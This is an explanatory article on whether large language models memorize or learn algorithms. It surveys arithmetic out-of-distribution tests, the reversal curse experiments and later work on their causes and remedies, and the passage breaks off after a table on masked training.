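# The reversal curse, multi-digit multiplication and compositional failures as evidence that language models memorize

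## What does it mean to say a model memorized instead of learning an algorithm?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Researchers have found tasks on which these models fail even though a person who knew the rule would find them trivial. A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to supply A when asked about B. Models that multiply short numbers well have made mistakes on longer ones, and models that have learned two facts have failed to combine them. Critics read these failures as a sign that the models memorize their training data instead of learning the rules behind it.

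Whether models memorize or learn algorithms matters for estimating how soon AI could become dangerous. If larger models only get better at recall, then systems that act competently in situations nobody has written about may be further away than recent progress suggests. This reason to worry less doesn't hold if the models do learn general procedures.

### How a language model works

A language model is trained on a very large collection of text, which software splits into tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program compares that prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine what it computes, to make the right token more likely. No one writes in a rule of grammar or a method for adding.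 Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of research by the company that makes Claude, describes the resulting strategies as inscrutable even to the developers.

When a model is in use, its weights stay fixed and it processes its context, which consists of the user's question, any accompanying documents, and whatever the model has already written. Each forward pass runs the context through the model's layers once and produces one token, which is added to the context before the next pass. A fact in the model's answer can therefore come from the weights, where training stored it, or from the context, where it is written out.

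A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence in a single pass. Models get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain of thought. Each written step becomes context for the next. With tool use, the model uses an outside program, such as a calculator or a search engine, for part of the task. Developers can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Researchers use fine-tuning to teach a model an invented fact and then test what it can do with that fact. These methods all affect how to interpret a failure. For example, a model that gets a long sum wrong in one pass may get it right when it writes out the steps. If it uses a calculator, a correct answer is weak evidence about its own arithmetic.

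### Four things people mean by memorization

The narrowest meaning of memorization is verbatim storage, where the model can reproduce a stretch of its training text word for word. *FictionalQA* (2025) measures this by giving the model the opening of a training passage and checking whether it produces the exact ending. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists stricter definitions, including one that counts only strings found in no more than a set number of training examples, which excludes widely copied text such as a famous speech. Language models do store some text verbatim, and *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) cites experiments that extracted such passages. But *FictionalQA* notes that models very often learn a fact without storing the wording of any document that contained it.

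A system that converses cannot work by verbatim storage alone. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that stores a response to every possible conversation up to some length. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that for conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, the machine's table would need 10^400 entries. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Anyone who holds that language models memorize must therefore mean something looser than verbatim storage.

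They may mean that the model answers a new question by adapting the answers to similar questions it stored from its training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes research on how models piece together memories from partly overlapping passages, or "fuzzy duplicates". A model that worked only this way would do better on new questions the more closely they resembled old ones. Given a famous riddle with one crucial detail changed, it would produce the answer to the original.

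Others use "memorization" to mean a collection of partial heuristics, rules of thumb that each cover some pattern in the input. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined several language models doing short calculations and found neurons, single units of the network, that behave like this. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other features, such as an even first number. No single neuron computes 158, but 158 gets the highest total score. Whether this counts as memorization depends on how the word is used. The paper's abstract concludes that models do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", while its closing pages describe the same mechanism as a combination of "many memorized rules".

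In the last sense, memorizing means learning a rule that holds only over the trained range. The sum of two numbers below 100 always has a hundreds digit of 0 or 1. A model trained only on such sums could learn to write 1 there if the tens column carries and 0 if it doesn't. This rule would give the correct hundreds digit for every sum in the training data but the wrong one for most sums of three-digit numbers.

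An algorithm consists of steps that apply to any input of the right form. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of the psychologist Gary Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, uses copying as its example. The rule f(x) = x gives an output for 1111 by substituting it for x, even if no one has tried 1111 before. By Marcus's definition, looking up an answer in a finite table does not count as applying such a rule.

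### Three ways to add two-digit numbers

Very different methods can produce the same answers. A lookup table that holds the sums of all 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 will return 95 for 36 + 59 without adding anything.

A model can also reach 95 using heuristics. Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models computes this sum and found one path through the network that estimates the size of the answer and another that determines the last digit exactly. With an estimate of about 92 and a last digit of 5, the nearest candidate is 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately.

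The carrying procedure that children learn for addition works column by column from the right. In each column, it takes two digits and a possible carry, and returns a digit to write down and a carry to pass on. Ten digits by ten digits by two carry states makes 200 cases, which are enough to add numbers of any length. The procedure therefore contains a small memorized table, but it is an algorithm because it applies the same table in every column.

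The three methods can give the same answers on every two-digit sum, so scores on those sums can't distinguish them. They give different results on a sum like 4,836 + 2,759, which is 7,595. The lookup table has no entry for it, just as a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has none for 13 × 12, a comparison made in *Representation in large language models* (2025). An estimate of about 7,600 with a last digit of 5 fits both 7,595 and 7,605. Carrying gets the exact answer in four columns. A bigger table would help only briefly, because the number of possible sums grows so fast. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) counts 10 billion possible five-digit additions, and a training run in that work covered at most 4 million examples, so a model that reliably adds unfamiliar five-digit numbers is not looking up the answers.

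Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, examined this question in a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The model trained on all 10,000 two-digit sums in the form 49+07=056, so its training data included all 200 column cases. It answered 92% of sums in that form correctly, but accuracy fell to 0.08% when Shintani added a zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056. A second version, trained on both layouts, answered 44% of the padded sums correctly but none of the genuine three-digit sums, even those with no carry into the hundreds.

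Further tests found that, even after training on both layouts, the model strongly preferred a hundreds digit that would mark a carry, even when a different digit was correct. This is an example of the range-bound rule defined earlier. Extra training examples aimed at this confusion reversed the preference, while an equal amount of ordinary extra data did not. The model still got fewer than 5% of three-digit sums entirely right, because it now often attached the wrong lower digits to correct upper ones. The network has one layer and is far smaller than a commercial model, so its scores are not direct evidence about Claude or GPT. They do show that a network can meet every ingredient of an algorithm in training and still fail to combine them.

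### Testing outside the training data

Most of the evidence in this debate comes from out-of-distribution tests, in which researchers work out what the training covered, change one thing systematically, and see whether the model still succeeds. They may reverse the direction in which a fact is stated, lengthen a problem, or combine known parts in a new way. Success on problems longer than any in training is called length generalization, and success on new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalization.

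Testing a model on randomly held-out examples does not show whether it memorized or learned an algorithm. Shintani held out a random fifth of the two-digit sums and tried a simple program that assembles answers from column cases it has already seen. The program scored 100%, since the remaining sums contained every case it needed. When Shintani instead held out every sum with certain pairs of final digits, the program scored zero. A version that also treated a + b and b + a as the same sum scored 85%. But a learner that has never seen 7 + 8 in either order can hardly be expected to know it. A fair test has to keep every component in the training data and hold out only certain combinations of them.

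Success on a well-designed test of this kind rules out a lookup table. Failure is harder to interpret because it is compatible with matching, heuristics, a range-bound rule, or a sound procedure that the model carries out unreliably. The pattern of errors can help distinguish these. Accuracy that collapses at the edge of the trained range, as it did in Shintani's network, suggests a rule tied to that range, whereas random slips would produce a gradual decline. If a model errs with probability p on each difficult carry, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n, so a 1% error rate and 50 difficult carries would leave about 60% of answers correct. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found that carrying errors by leading models of 2025 largely fit this pattern.

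The same scores have supported opposite readings from early on. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, reported 100% accuracy on two-digit addition and 80.2% on three-digit addition, with weaker results on longer numbers. A critic could argue that accuracy fell where the model's memorized answers ran out. The GPT-3 team checked for memorization by searching the training data for its three-digit test problems, and also examined the wrong answers. Many were missing a carry, which the team took as a sign that the model was attempting the computation. Missing carries are evidence against a table of stored correct answers, but they are much weaker evidence that the model had learned the school procedure, since a loose set of heuristics could also miss a carry.

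### The argument before language models

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked the idea that the human mind is, at the level of thought, a network of simple connected units, the kind of network from which today's language models descend. They observed that people who have one ability also have related ones. For example, any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English by memorizing an enormous phrase book might be able to say only one of these, because any part of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts, like sentences, are built from reusable parts. They were willing to bet that this holds for animals too, and that any creature able to learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can also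 learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could serve as the hardware for a system that manipulates symbols. They also noted that people do better at language with more time, or with pencil and paper, and took this to mean that the underlying knowledge is general and that errors come from limited memory and attention. The same reasoning seems to apply to a language model that fails in a single forward pass but succeeds when it writes out its steps.

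Marcus's *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) moved the argument from what networks can represent to what they can learn. He trained a small network to copy ten-digit binary numbers, and it learned the task when its training included all 1,024 of them. When it was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0, it changed the final 1 of an odd number to a 0. People who see a few such examples infer that the task is to copy. Marcus traced the difference to the training formula, which multiplies each adjustment to a connection by the activity of the input it comes from, so the connections from an input that is always zero never change. The network also adjusts each output separately, so nothing it learns about the other nine digits carries over to the tenth, and training on more even numbers would not have helped. He granted that the network's answer was a reasonable conclusion from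 its data, though not the one people draw.

Marcus used this to define a general boundary, the "training space". An input lies inside it if every feature value it contains, such as a 1 in the last place, occurred somewhere in training. He argued that the standard networks of the time could generalize only inside this space. He was more careful in his 2001 chapter, where he wrote that some networks do implement rules, and that whether a network must, can or cannot do so depends partly on how it encodes its inputs.

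Marcus showed that a network trained on sentences like "a rose is a rose" could not complete "a blicket is a", because "blicket" had its own input unit, which was never active in training. A modern language model breaks an invented word into tokens that appeared many times in its training data, so the word no longer falls outside the training space as he defined it. It is still unclear how well models handle new arrangements of familiar pieces. Marcus has maintained that his criticism carries over, writing in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* that his 1998 experiments still held and citing work on newer networks by Brenden Lake, Marco Baroni and others.

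A person who hears that the sibling of Cain is Abel can infer at once that the sibling of Abel is Cain. In the 1998 paper, Marcus argued that a well-known 1980s network that learned family relationships could not make this inference, except for people on whom it had trained heavily. In 2023, researchers reported a closely related failure in large language models and named it the reversal curse.

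## What is the reversal curse, and how was it shown?

The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained only on "A is B" to produce A when asked about B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) introduced the name in *The Reversal Curse* and gave the example of Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman to travel to space. If every training sentence about this fact starts with her name, the model may learn to answer "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" But when asked who the first woman in space was, it is no more likely to give her name than a random one. The claim is about autoregressive models, which write from left to right, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

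Testing the claim requires knowing the order in which the training text stated a fact. Nobody can be sure of that for a model trained on a large part of the web, so the researchers invented facts and fine-tuned existing models on them.

### Invented celebrities

The team used OpenAI's model GPT-4 to write a list of names and a list of descriptions, then paired them at random to create people such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne, composer of "Abyssal Melodies". Thirty of these people appeared only in sentences that put the name first, thirty only in sentences that put the description first, and thirty in both kinds of sentence. The third group gave the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. The team wrote each fact in 30 wordings that kept the order, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the sentences, and tested it with prompts worded differently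 from anything in the training set.

The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did well when the prompt followed the trained order. For people introduced by their descriptions, it gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked questions such as who composed "Abyssal Melodies". For people introduced by name, it produced the exact description 50.0% of the time, a lower score partly because a description is harder to match word for word. When the prompt reversed the trained order, the scores were 0.1% for people introduced by description and 0.0% for people introduced by name.

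Training could make the correct name more likely without making it the most likely, and the model would still score zero. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set, in three training runs at each of four model sizes. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probabilities were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one, or roughly one in 35,000 and one in 29,000. None of the twelve differences was statistically significant, so the test found no sign that the models had learned the reversed facts. In eleven of the twelve runs, the correct name was slightly less likely on average than the random one.

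Nothing the team varied made a difference. The result was the same for GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion weights and for a model from Meta's Llama-1 family under many training settings. Training on 30 wordings of each fact did not help, and neither did including some people whose facts appeared in both orders. With 40,000 training sentences, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained direction but still scored zero in reverse. Training a short artificial prefix to the input, instead of the model's weights, also failed.

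GPT-3 could recall what it had learned when the wording changed but not when the order was reversed, much as a telephone directory sorted by surname helps people find someone's number but not the owner of a number. These results do not fit verbatim storage, because a model that had only stored sentences would have struggled with the new wordings.

### Reversing a fact in the prompt

The same models answered almost perfectly when the fact was in their context. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples of the task, followed by a sentence such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'", and asked for the composer. GPT-3 scored 100% at every size and in both directions, except for a single 96.67% for the smallest model. The test is easy, because the model only has to copy the correct half of the sentence, but it shows that GPT-3 could handle a reversed question,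 so the failure lies in how training on a sentence changes the weights.

Berglund and colleagues considered it useful but too simple to call the reversal curse a failure of logic, in which a model doesn't infer from "A is identical to B" that B is identical to A. A language model learns to predict what people write, which is different from what is true, so it could in principle draw the inference and still not write it down. They put more weight on a failure to learn from a pattern in the data. People often state a fact in one order and then the other, sometimes in the same document, so a model that had learned this pattern should give the second version a higher probability after training on the first. Training GPT-3 on one version did not raise the probability it gave to the other.

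*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that sentences in natural language are rarely reversible. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness", and there is good reason for a model trained on ordinary text not to treat "is" as an equals sign. The objection is effective against the general slogan about "A is B", but less so against the experiment, in which each description was intended to identify one person. If Hawthorne is *the* composer of a particular symphony, the question of who composed it has a definite answer, and the paper grants that one might reasonably expect truly symmetric knowledge to reverse.

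### Real parents and reversed instructions

A second experiment tested for the curse in facts that models had learned from ordinary training. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their parents. It succeeded 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the team gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for the child, it named the celebrity for only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. In the best-known case, GPT-4 identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

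GPT-4 may have been able to name the child but refused to, because OpenAI had trained it to be careful with information about private individuals. When a reporter asked it the question for The Decoder's article *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son*, it declined on privacy grounds. But the Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. A different prompt might have raised the scores somewhat.

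More importantly, nobody controlled the models' training data. Owain Evans, who managed the project, suggested that web pages describe Pfeiffer as Cruise's mother far more often than they describe Cruise as Pfeiffer's son. If so, the gap is what the reversal curse predicts, because a model that reversed facts automatically would not need both versions. But an obscure name may also be a poor cue because several people share it, or because the person has gone by more than one name, as Cruise's mother has. The researchers called their conclusions from this experiment tentative, and the 79% and 33% are best read as an illustration of how the curse might show up in practice.

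The third experiment returned to controlled training, this time with instructions. The researchers wrote 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". They trained one set of Llama-1 models on instructions that put the question first ("Answer this question with that answer") and another on instructions that put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that question"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, which gave the models many examples of the instructions being followed. The researchers then tested the models on the remaining 100 questions.

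Models trained on question-first instructions answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, while those trained on answer-first instructions stayed below 7%. The authors attribute the second group's correct answers to chance, since a model can sometimes give the right answer by repeating a related one from its training. Both groups faced the same questions in the same format, and their training instructions had the same meaning and differed only in order. This makes it harder to explain the result by something peculiar to names and biographies.

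### Evidence from other methods

Fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences adds little to a model that has already processed billions. A critic could suspect that the model learns facts less deeply this way, and that it could recall facts from its main training run in either direction. Two other groups published evidence on this question in 2023.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a statistical method that estimates, without retraining the model, how much a given training passage affects the probability of a given output. They applied it to models of up to 52 billion weights. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington," the training passages that most increased the probability of "George Washington" consistently contained a phrase like "first President of the United States"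 followed by the name. In the larger models, the wording of the phrase could vary a good deal, but the name still came after it.

To examine this more closely, the team invented a first President of the Republic of Astrobia, Zorald Pfaff, and estimated how much different sentences about him influenced the model's ability to supply his name. Reworded sentences kept their influence if the name stayed at the end. A sentence that began with the name had much less influence, and deleting the words about being president of Astrobia did not change it. The reversed sentence made the string "Zorald Pfaff" somewhat more likely in general but conveyed nothing about his office. The pattern was the same for gleem, an invented substance composed of "hydrogenium and oxium".

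Order also mattered for translation, a more complex skill than recalling a name. When a model translated an English passage into Mandarin, the most influential training passages mostly had English followed by Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages cut the influence by at least a factor of ten. Their printed example shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020. Subtracting that score from both figures makes the drop about tenfold.

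The researchers stress that the method estimates the effect of small changes around a model's final weights, so it could miss learning that depends on many weights changing together over a long training run. It therefore remained possible that models learn to generalize across word order in this way.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, ruled out much of that possibility by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The researchers then trained the models to answer ten kinds of reverse question about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Some questions, such as one asking for the full name of someone born on a certain date, were hard or had several possible answers. The easiest gave all six facts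 and asked only for a first name.

Accuracy was close to zero even on the easiest question. It stayed there when each person had five differently worded biographies, with the sentences shuffled and each sentence beginning with the person's full name. Similarly varied biographies had allowed similar models to answer forward questions with more than 96% accuracy. Larger models and a dataset 50 times the size made no difference. The models also had a far stronger hint than in the celebrity experiment, because they trained on reverse questions with their answers for some 50,000 people. They learned the form of the task but still could not answer reverse questions about anyone else. Accuracy improved only when the biographies placed some of the facts before the name.

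Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. GPT-4 had presumably processed the book many times, so lack of exposure probably doesn't explain the gap. But reciting a novel calls for word-for-word memory, and few people who know a poem by heart can recite it backwards. The biographies are better evidence, because answering a question about who was born in Princeton does not call for recitation.

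The two authors concluded that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period." This conclusion applied to the models and training methods of 2023. Later work such as *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* describes training objectives that reduce the failure, though *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) still treats it in its title as a basic failure of generalization.

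### What multiple-choice questions revealed

All the controlled experiments above asked a model to produce an answer unaided. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six small open models, including versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on the invented celebrities from the 2023 study. They then asked about each person with both an open question and a multiple-choice question with four options.

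| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Description | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Name | 5–11% | 24–28% |

The ranges cover the six models, and the scores for open questions measure how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the response. Lin and colleagues reproduced the reversal curse on open questions. Models trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" could almost never name the director when asked, but on multiple-choice questions they usually picked Barrington from four options. The fact was in the weights, and the models could use it to answer a reversed question if the name was among the options.

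Models trained on sentences with the description first could name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" when given no options, but did no better than guessing when the name was one of four options. To find out why, Lin and colleagues prompted the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The models overwhelmingly wrote sentences that began with a name. One model, fine-tuned on the fact that Uriah Hawthorne composed the symphony, wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose Pendleton. The researchers call this tendency a "thinking bias", in which models given a question about a person start from the names in it and try to recall facts about each.

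This would account for both halves of the table. A model that learned facts with the name first can take each of the four names, recall the description that goes with it, and see which one matches the question. This requires recall only in the trained direction, from name to description. A model that learned facts with the description first has nothing stored under the names, so it can't use them to recall the descriptions. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of three did not change this pattern, and practice questions about other invented people helped only with those people.

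Lin and colleagues conclude that the curse is mainly a problem of backward recall, and that their results count against the claim that models can't grasp that A and B are the same. They considered the simpler explanation that the models just picked the name that had appeared near the description in training. They thought this could not be the full explanation, because the description-first sentences also put the two together and produced no such success. Their evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones of the time, and they did not establish what causes the preference for names.

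This result limits what the 2023 experiments can show about memorization. A model that scored zero on open questions could not retrieve the name from the description, but it may still have had the fact and been able to use it for more than completing sentences like those in its training data.

### Do people do better?

People also find it harder to recall things in reverse. Berglund and colleagues note that most people recite the alphabet more slowly backward, and they cite psychological studies in which backward recall was harder than forward recall. But they knew of no case in which people failed completely in the reverse direction, as the models did. Much of the research they cite concerns lists and sequences, where position matters. Experiments in which people learn pairs are a closer comparison.

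Those experiments mostly favor people. Chartier and Fagot (2022), in *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)*, summarize research from the 1950s and 1960s in which people who learned pairs of words in one order also seemed to form the reverse association, though researchers disagreed about whether it was as strong as the forward one. But Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, report that a review of 37 human studies found methodological problems in nearly all of them. Many showed both items on the screen at once, which may have taught the pair in both directions, and others used instructions that hinted at the reverse relation.

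Navarro and Wasserman designed a task without these flaws. Participants saw a picture and had to choose its partner from two others, over hundreds of trials. The pairings worked in only one direction, so if B was the right answer to A, A was a wrong answer to B. Anyone who automatically reversed the pairs would be drawn to the wrong picture on some trials. People made more mistakes on those trials, even when a one-second gap separated the first picture from the choices. They had learned the reverse association even though nobody taught it and it lowered their scores.

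Other primates seem to lack this tendency. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* (van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues, 2025), people and macaques learned over three days to associate pictures with sounds in a fixed order. Brain scans then measured their surprise at mismatched pairs. The 31 people reacted to mismatches in both the learned and the reversed order, while the monkeys reacted only in the learned order. The first experiment included only two monkeys, but van Kerkoerle and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 20 baboons that had learned pairs of shapes with over 80% accuracy. When the order was reversed, the baboons' accuracy fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

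The reversal curse therefore marks a real difference between people and the language models of 2023. But baboons fail the same test, and we wouldn't conclude from this that they are lookup tables. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because participants in these studies learned only a handful of pairs and could mentally rehearse them in either direction before the test. A model has no such opportunity during training, which adjusts the weights to make B more likely after A and then moves on to the next piece of text.

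## Why does learning a fact in one direction not teach the other, and what changes that?

The 2023 experiments showed that a left-to-right model trained on "A is B" still answers the reversed question at chance. What a single training step changes explains much of this result.

### A fact as one cell in a table

A hypothetical model has a vocabulary of four words: the names of two invented people, Barrington and Hawthorne, and the titles of their works, *Journey* and *Abyssal*. It reads one word and predicts the next. Its weights are a table of scores, with a row for each input word and a column for each possible next word. To turn a row into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. All scores start at zero, so each word initially has a 25% probability of coming next.

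Training on "Barrington → *Journey*" changes only the Barrington row. With a step size of 1, the usual training rule raises the score of the correct word by one minus its current probability, and lowers every other score by that word's own probability. After one step the table looks like this:

| Word read | Barrington | Hawthorne | *Journey* | *Abyssal* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
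| Hawthorne | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Journey* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Abyssal* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of *Journey* after Barrington is now e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25), about 48%, and further steps push it toward 100%. The reversed question starts from *Journey*, so the answer depends on the third row, where Barrington's score is still zero and its probability still 25%. Training on Hawthorne and *Abyssal* in both orders would update the second and fourth rows but not the third. In the same way, Marcus's copying network failed in 1998 because one of its inputs was never active in training. In real text some other word would follow *Journey*, so the third row would change, but Barrington would not become more likely.

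Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that the problem survives in less artificial models. In one proof, each word is a long list of random numbers, so the rows overlap slightly and training on one fact can leak into others. Let L be the model's average error on its training data and L_rev its error on a reversed fact. At any time t in training,

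L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε,

where ε can be as close to zero as one likes if the lists are long enough. With ε = 0.01, training that cuts the ordinary error to a thousandth of its starting value still leaves at least 93% of the reversed error. A second proof covers a transformer with one layer, again under simplifying assumptions. The probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction and never exceeds 1/M in the other, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

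They then trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both directions and another 60 in only one. Over ten runs, it learned its training data almost perfectly but did no better than random guessing on the 60 missing reversals. Inside the network, the scores linking two names were large for every direction that had appeared in training and close to zero for those that had not.

A training rule that also raised the score of the reversed statement would avoid the reversal curse, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it would teach a model "tall is John" from "John is tall". One-way updates suit most language and are a drawback only where the reverse also holds. On this account, a network could have the curse even if it had learned general procedures for everything else.

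### Is it a binding problem?

In the table, "Barrington" as a word read and "Barrington" as a word produced are unrelated items. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Boshi Wang and Huan Sun argue that transformers similarly form separate representations of the same person or thing. One forms in the lower layers when the model reads a name, and the other forms in the upper layers when it is about to write that name. Nothing in ordinary training makes the two match. Wang and Sun conjecture that the reversal curse is an example of what cognitive scientists call the binding problem, the task of joining scattered information into one item.

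To test this, they removed names and gave each entity a single learned representation. They trained ordinary transformers on facts about 2,500 to 100,000 entities, given in both directions, and facts about a separate group, given in only one. On the missing reversals, the models reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always comes first in the model's ranking and 0.5 means it always comes second. When the researchers gave the entities two-token names, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0.0% at every depth they tried.

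The success without names is compatible with the theorem of Zhu and colleagues, whose entities also had one token each, because the theorem covers only a one-layer model whose weights start at zero. The 24-layer experiment had only 140 two-way pairs to learn from, while Wang and Sun used thousands of entities, trained for up to 3 million steps and reported the best result reached during training. Their finding shows that the architecture can learn to reverse facts, even though training on names didn't produce this ability.

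They propose a second cause, which they call entanglement. Suppose one training step corrects the representations of two entities, a and b. If α and β are the patterns of neuron activity that their names set off, the change to a is

Δa = −η(‖α‖² g_a + (α·β) g_b),

where η is the step size and g_a and g_b are the error gradients for a and b. If the patterns don't overlap, α·β is zero and a gets only its own correction. Tom Smith and Tom Stone share a first name, so their patterns overlap. If α·β is a fifth of ‖α‖², part of what the model learns about Stone alters its representation of Smith, with a fifth of the weight of Smith's own correction.

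Wang and Sun's alternative design is based on the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), proposed by Yann LeCun. It predicts the representation of the next entity instead of its name. The part of the network that recognizes an entity in the input also supplies the target for the prediction, so the entity has the same representation as input and as target. This model learned to reverse facts about named entities, but deeper versions did so less well, and their performance dropped to nearly zero when 20 entities shared each part of a name.

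Adding a memory layer, which gives each name its own slot, improved results far more than widening the network to about the same number of weights. A memory layer made no difference in a standard transformer, so separating the names helps only if both roles share a representation. The researchers also used the design for arithmetic with facts stored in the weights, such as "X equals 5" and "X plus Y equals Z". After the model adds 5 and 3, it needs a reversal to get from "the sum of X and Y is Z" to "Z equals 8". On problems with roughly 400 to 6,500 facts, the model outscored OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their context.

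This is still far from a general solution. Wang and Sun had to tell the model where each entity was in the text, and their memory layer assumes that every name belongs to exactly one thing, which would cause problems with synonyms. Their account is also compatible with the table. The table shows which update is missing, and binding may explain why learning about a name in one role helps so little when the name appears in the other.

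### Training on reversed text

The most direct remedy is to supply text in which B comes before A. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this automatically by training on every passage twice, once as written and once backward. The backward text is something like a second language for the model, which learns from it to predict A from B.

Training on reversed text can help, but the result depends on how the text is reversed. On an artificial task where standard training scored zero, reversing the text word by word raised accuracy to 95.8% for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names. This method reverses the names too, so a model that has learned "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" still has to turn it back into "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Keeping each name intact while reversing everything around it gave 100% accuracy at every name length. Cutting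 the text into random chunks and reversing their order also worked, as long as the chunks were at least as long as the names.

When the training text gave an invented celebrity's name before the description, the score of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights at naming the person from the description rose from 0% to 99%. When the description came first, the model's score at producing the description from the name rose from 4% to 70%.

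The gains on real facts were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens in each direction, and compared it with one trained on two trillion ordinary tokens using the same computing power. Given a celebrity's parent and ten attempts, the best version named the celebrity 10.4% of the time, against 3.9% for the ordinary model. But it averaged 47.6 on nine standard benchmarks, against the ordinary model's 49.4. A version using random chunks lost only 0.6 points on the benchmarks, but named the celebrity just 6.6% of the time.

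The method also teaches only the directions that the backward text contains. On the invented biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li's 2023 experiment, a model trained on text reversed with names intact could name a person from all six facts 99% of the time, but almost never from the birth date alone. In a backward biography the name comes after all six facts, so the model learns to produce the name from all six together.

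### Hiding words instead of reversing them

Masked training hides some of the words in a passage and trains the model to restore them from the words on both sides. In a sentence about Barrington and her film, hiding *Journey* teaches the model to predict the film from the director, while hiding Barrington teaches it to predict the director from the film, which left-to-right training on the same sentence never does.

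In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026), Julian Coda-Forno, Jane Wang and Arslan Chaudhry compared ordinary next-token training with two forms of masking. The first was the method used to train BERT, Google's 2018 model, in which every position can draw on the whole sentence. The second kept a left-to-right model but put a copy of each sentence with some words hidden before the complete version, so that the model had B in its context while producing A. The training data stated many facts in both orders, to teach the model that the relations were reversible. The test used facts that had appeared in only one order.

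| Dataset | Next-token training | BERT-style masking | Left-to-right with masked copies | Either masking method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-symbol facts | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

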